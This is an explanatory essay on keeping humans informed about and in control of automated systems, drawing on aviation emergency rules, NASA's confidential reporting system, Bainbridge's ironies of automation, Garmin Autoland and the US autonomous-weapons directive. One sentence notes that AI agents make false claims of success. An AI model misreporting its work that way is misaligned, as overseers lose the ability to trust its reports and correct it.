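US law allows the pilot in command to deviate from any of the general flight rules as far as needed to meet an emergency that requires immediate action. But according to the FAA, a pilot who deviates from a controller's clearance in this way must notify air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance.

The rule still works in an emergency that nobody foresaw because it doesn't list the emergencies it covers. Programmers can write exceptions for a robotaxi, such as permission to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry, but each exception covers a case that somebody thought of. They could easily write a general exception, but it would be hard to trust because the car would also use it when it wrongly detected an emergency. If a fleet made 500,000 trips a week and made that mistake on 1 trip in 10,000, it would break traffic rules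 needlessly 50 times a week.

Captains also misjudge emergencies, but they have to justify their decisions in person, may lose their licences over them, and are on board if something goes wrong. None of this can restrain a machine, so responsibility passes to a company whose staff may learn of the decision only afterwards. A car could instead request permission from a remote employee with the authority to grant it, if the link works and there is time to wait.

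### Reports that nobody had to write

Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which pilots, controllers and others can confidentially report hazards and their own mistakes. It has received roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA collects them so that people don't have to confess directly to the FAA, which could punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

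An operator's report can contain things that no recorder captures. When the lone captain in NASA's simulator selected the wrong autopilot mode, a flight recorder would have shown the aircraft descending as commanded, but only the captain could report that he had meant to stay level.

Defenders of automation reasonably reply that machines record nearly everything and have no motive to hide mistakes. Engineers can replay a robotaxi's data moment by moment, whereas memories fade and people adjust them in their own favour. Many people also don't report problems. In a survey of 7,200 European airline pilots in the summer of 2026, 24.2% said that when they were too tired or unfit to fly, they flew anyway and did not report it. Only 11.9% trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). A pilots' association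 published the results, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, so the true share who stay silent could be lower, but it would still be much too high to assume that a human on board will report a problem.

But AI agents make false claims of success even though they have no pride or reputation to defend. The companies that hold the logs also decide what to pass on, and they have reputations to protect. Cruise's car recorded itself dragging the woman along the road, but the company's first written report to the federal regulator omitted this. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

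A complete record is also too long for anyone to read. If 4,000 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day, watching all 40,000 hours of video would take 5,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Software therefore has to pick out the moments worth reviewing, and it will tend to skip those in which the car detected nothing unusual, including failures the car missed. A pilot makes this selection herself when she reports a flight that frightened her. Her selection is also biased, so 1,964 reports a week can reveal a new hazard but can't measure how common it is.

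### The supervisor with nothing to do

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned the value of a human backup in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, including watching for rare failures, which people do badly. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, and they may have to take over when the job is hardest. Keeping a log was one traditional way to hold an operator's attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

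The solo period in the EASA study was five times as long as Bainbridge's half hour. In a companion report on flying whole trips with a single pilot, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) reach her problem by a different argument. The pilot might collapse at any moment, so the aircraft would have to be able to fly and land by itself. The pilot would then be useful for making decisions in unforeseen situations, and the rest of the job would be monitoring. Moving that person to a desk on the ground doesn't help much, because the researchers expect boredom and sudden jumps in workload there too, and the radio link could also fail.

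How much is lost without an operator depends on whether the operator would have been paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

A second pilot is a much better backup than Bainbridge's argument might suggest, perhaps because sharing the work keeps both pilots occupied. Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data from the 1980s that include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The data may exaggerate the contrast, since they could easily omit a charter pilot who felt ill but managed to land alone.

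Today, automation could save some of those charter flights. Garmin's Autoland, available on some small aircraft, takes over if a passenger presses a button or if the system determines that the pilot is not flying safely. It chooses a runway, taking weather, fuel and terrain into account. It then announces its plan over the radio in a synthetic voice, lands and stops the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically, sent controllers an automated message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Neither pilot was incapacitated. According to the aircraft's operator, both put on their oxygen masks and then chose to leave the system in control because the situation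 was complex.

The landing is good evidence that the system could rescue an unconscious crew, although this crew was conscious. The system's automated distress message gave controllers the position, the runway and the time of landing, which was all they needed to clear the way. It gave the wrong reason for the landing, because the system had a prepared message for a pilot who couldn't fly but none for two pilots who chose not to. The error did no harm here because the runway had to be clear in either case, but a similar error could matter in an emergency where the right help depends on the cause.

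### Weapons that must stop or ask

The US Department of Defense requires weapons to follow a version of "confess". Under the January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an engagement within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses communications, it must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

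This directive gives a weapon less freedom in an emergency, whereas a captain would have more. The difference makes sense when holding fire is harmless, as it is for most attacks, but less so for a system defending a ship against an incoming missile, because the ship may be sunk while the system waits for an operator.

The rule also depends on what the weapon can detect. A weapon can check whether its time limit has passed and, as long as nobody is spoofing its position, whether it is still inside its permitted area. It cannot measure whether an attack still matches the commander's intentions, and in a war the enemy will try to jam the link it would need to request confirmation.

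Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 directive, warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that if a failure went undetected, identical weapons would repeat the same mistake and keep firing until somebody stopped them or they ran out of ammunition. Robotaxis have repeated a mistake in a similar way, driving one after another into the same closed lane. If 50 weapons shared a flaw, each fired once every two minutes, and commanders needed ten minutes to notice and shut them down, the weapons could fire 250 times at the wrong targets.

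Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) opens with Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov's first reason is the hardest kind of judgement to automate, because it depends on understanding what an attack would be meant to achieve.

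Petrov's example doesn't show that a person in his position would usually make the right decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries with human crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had only moments to decide and, unlike Petrov, had no second source of information to compare with their display.
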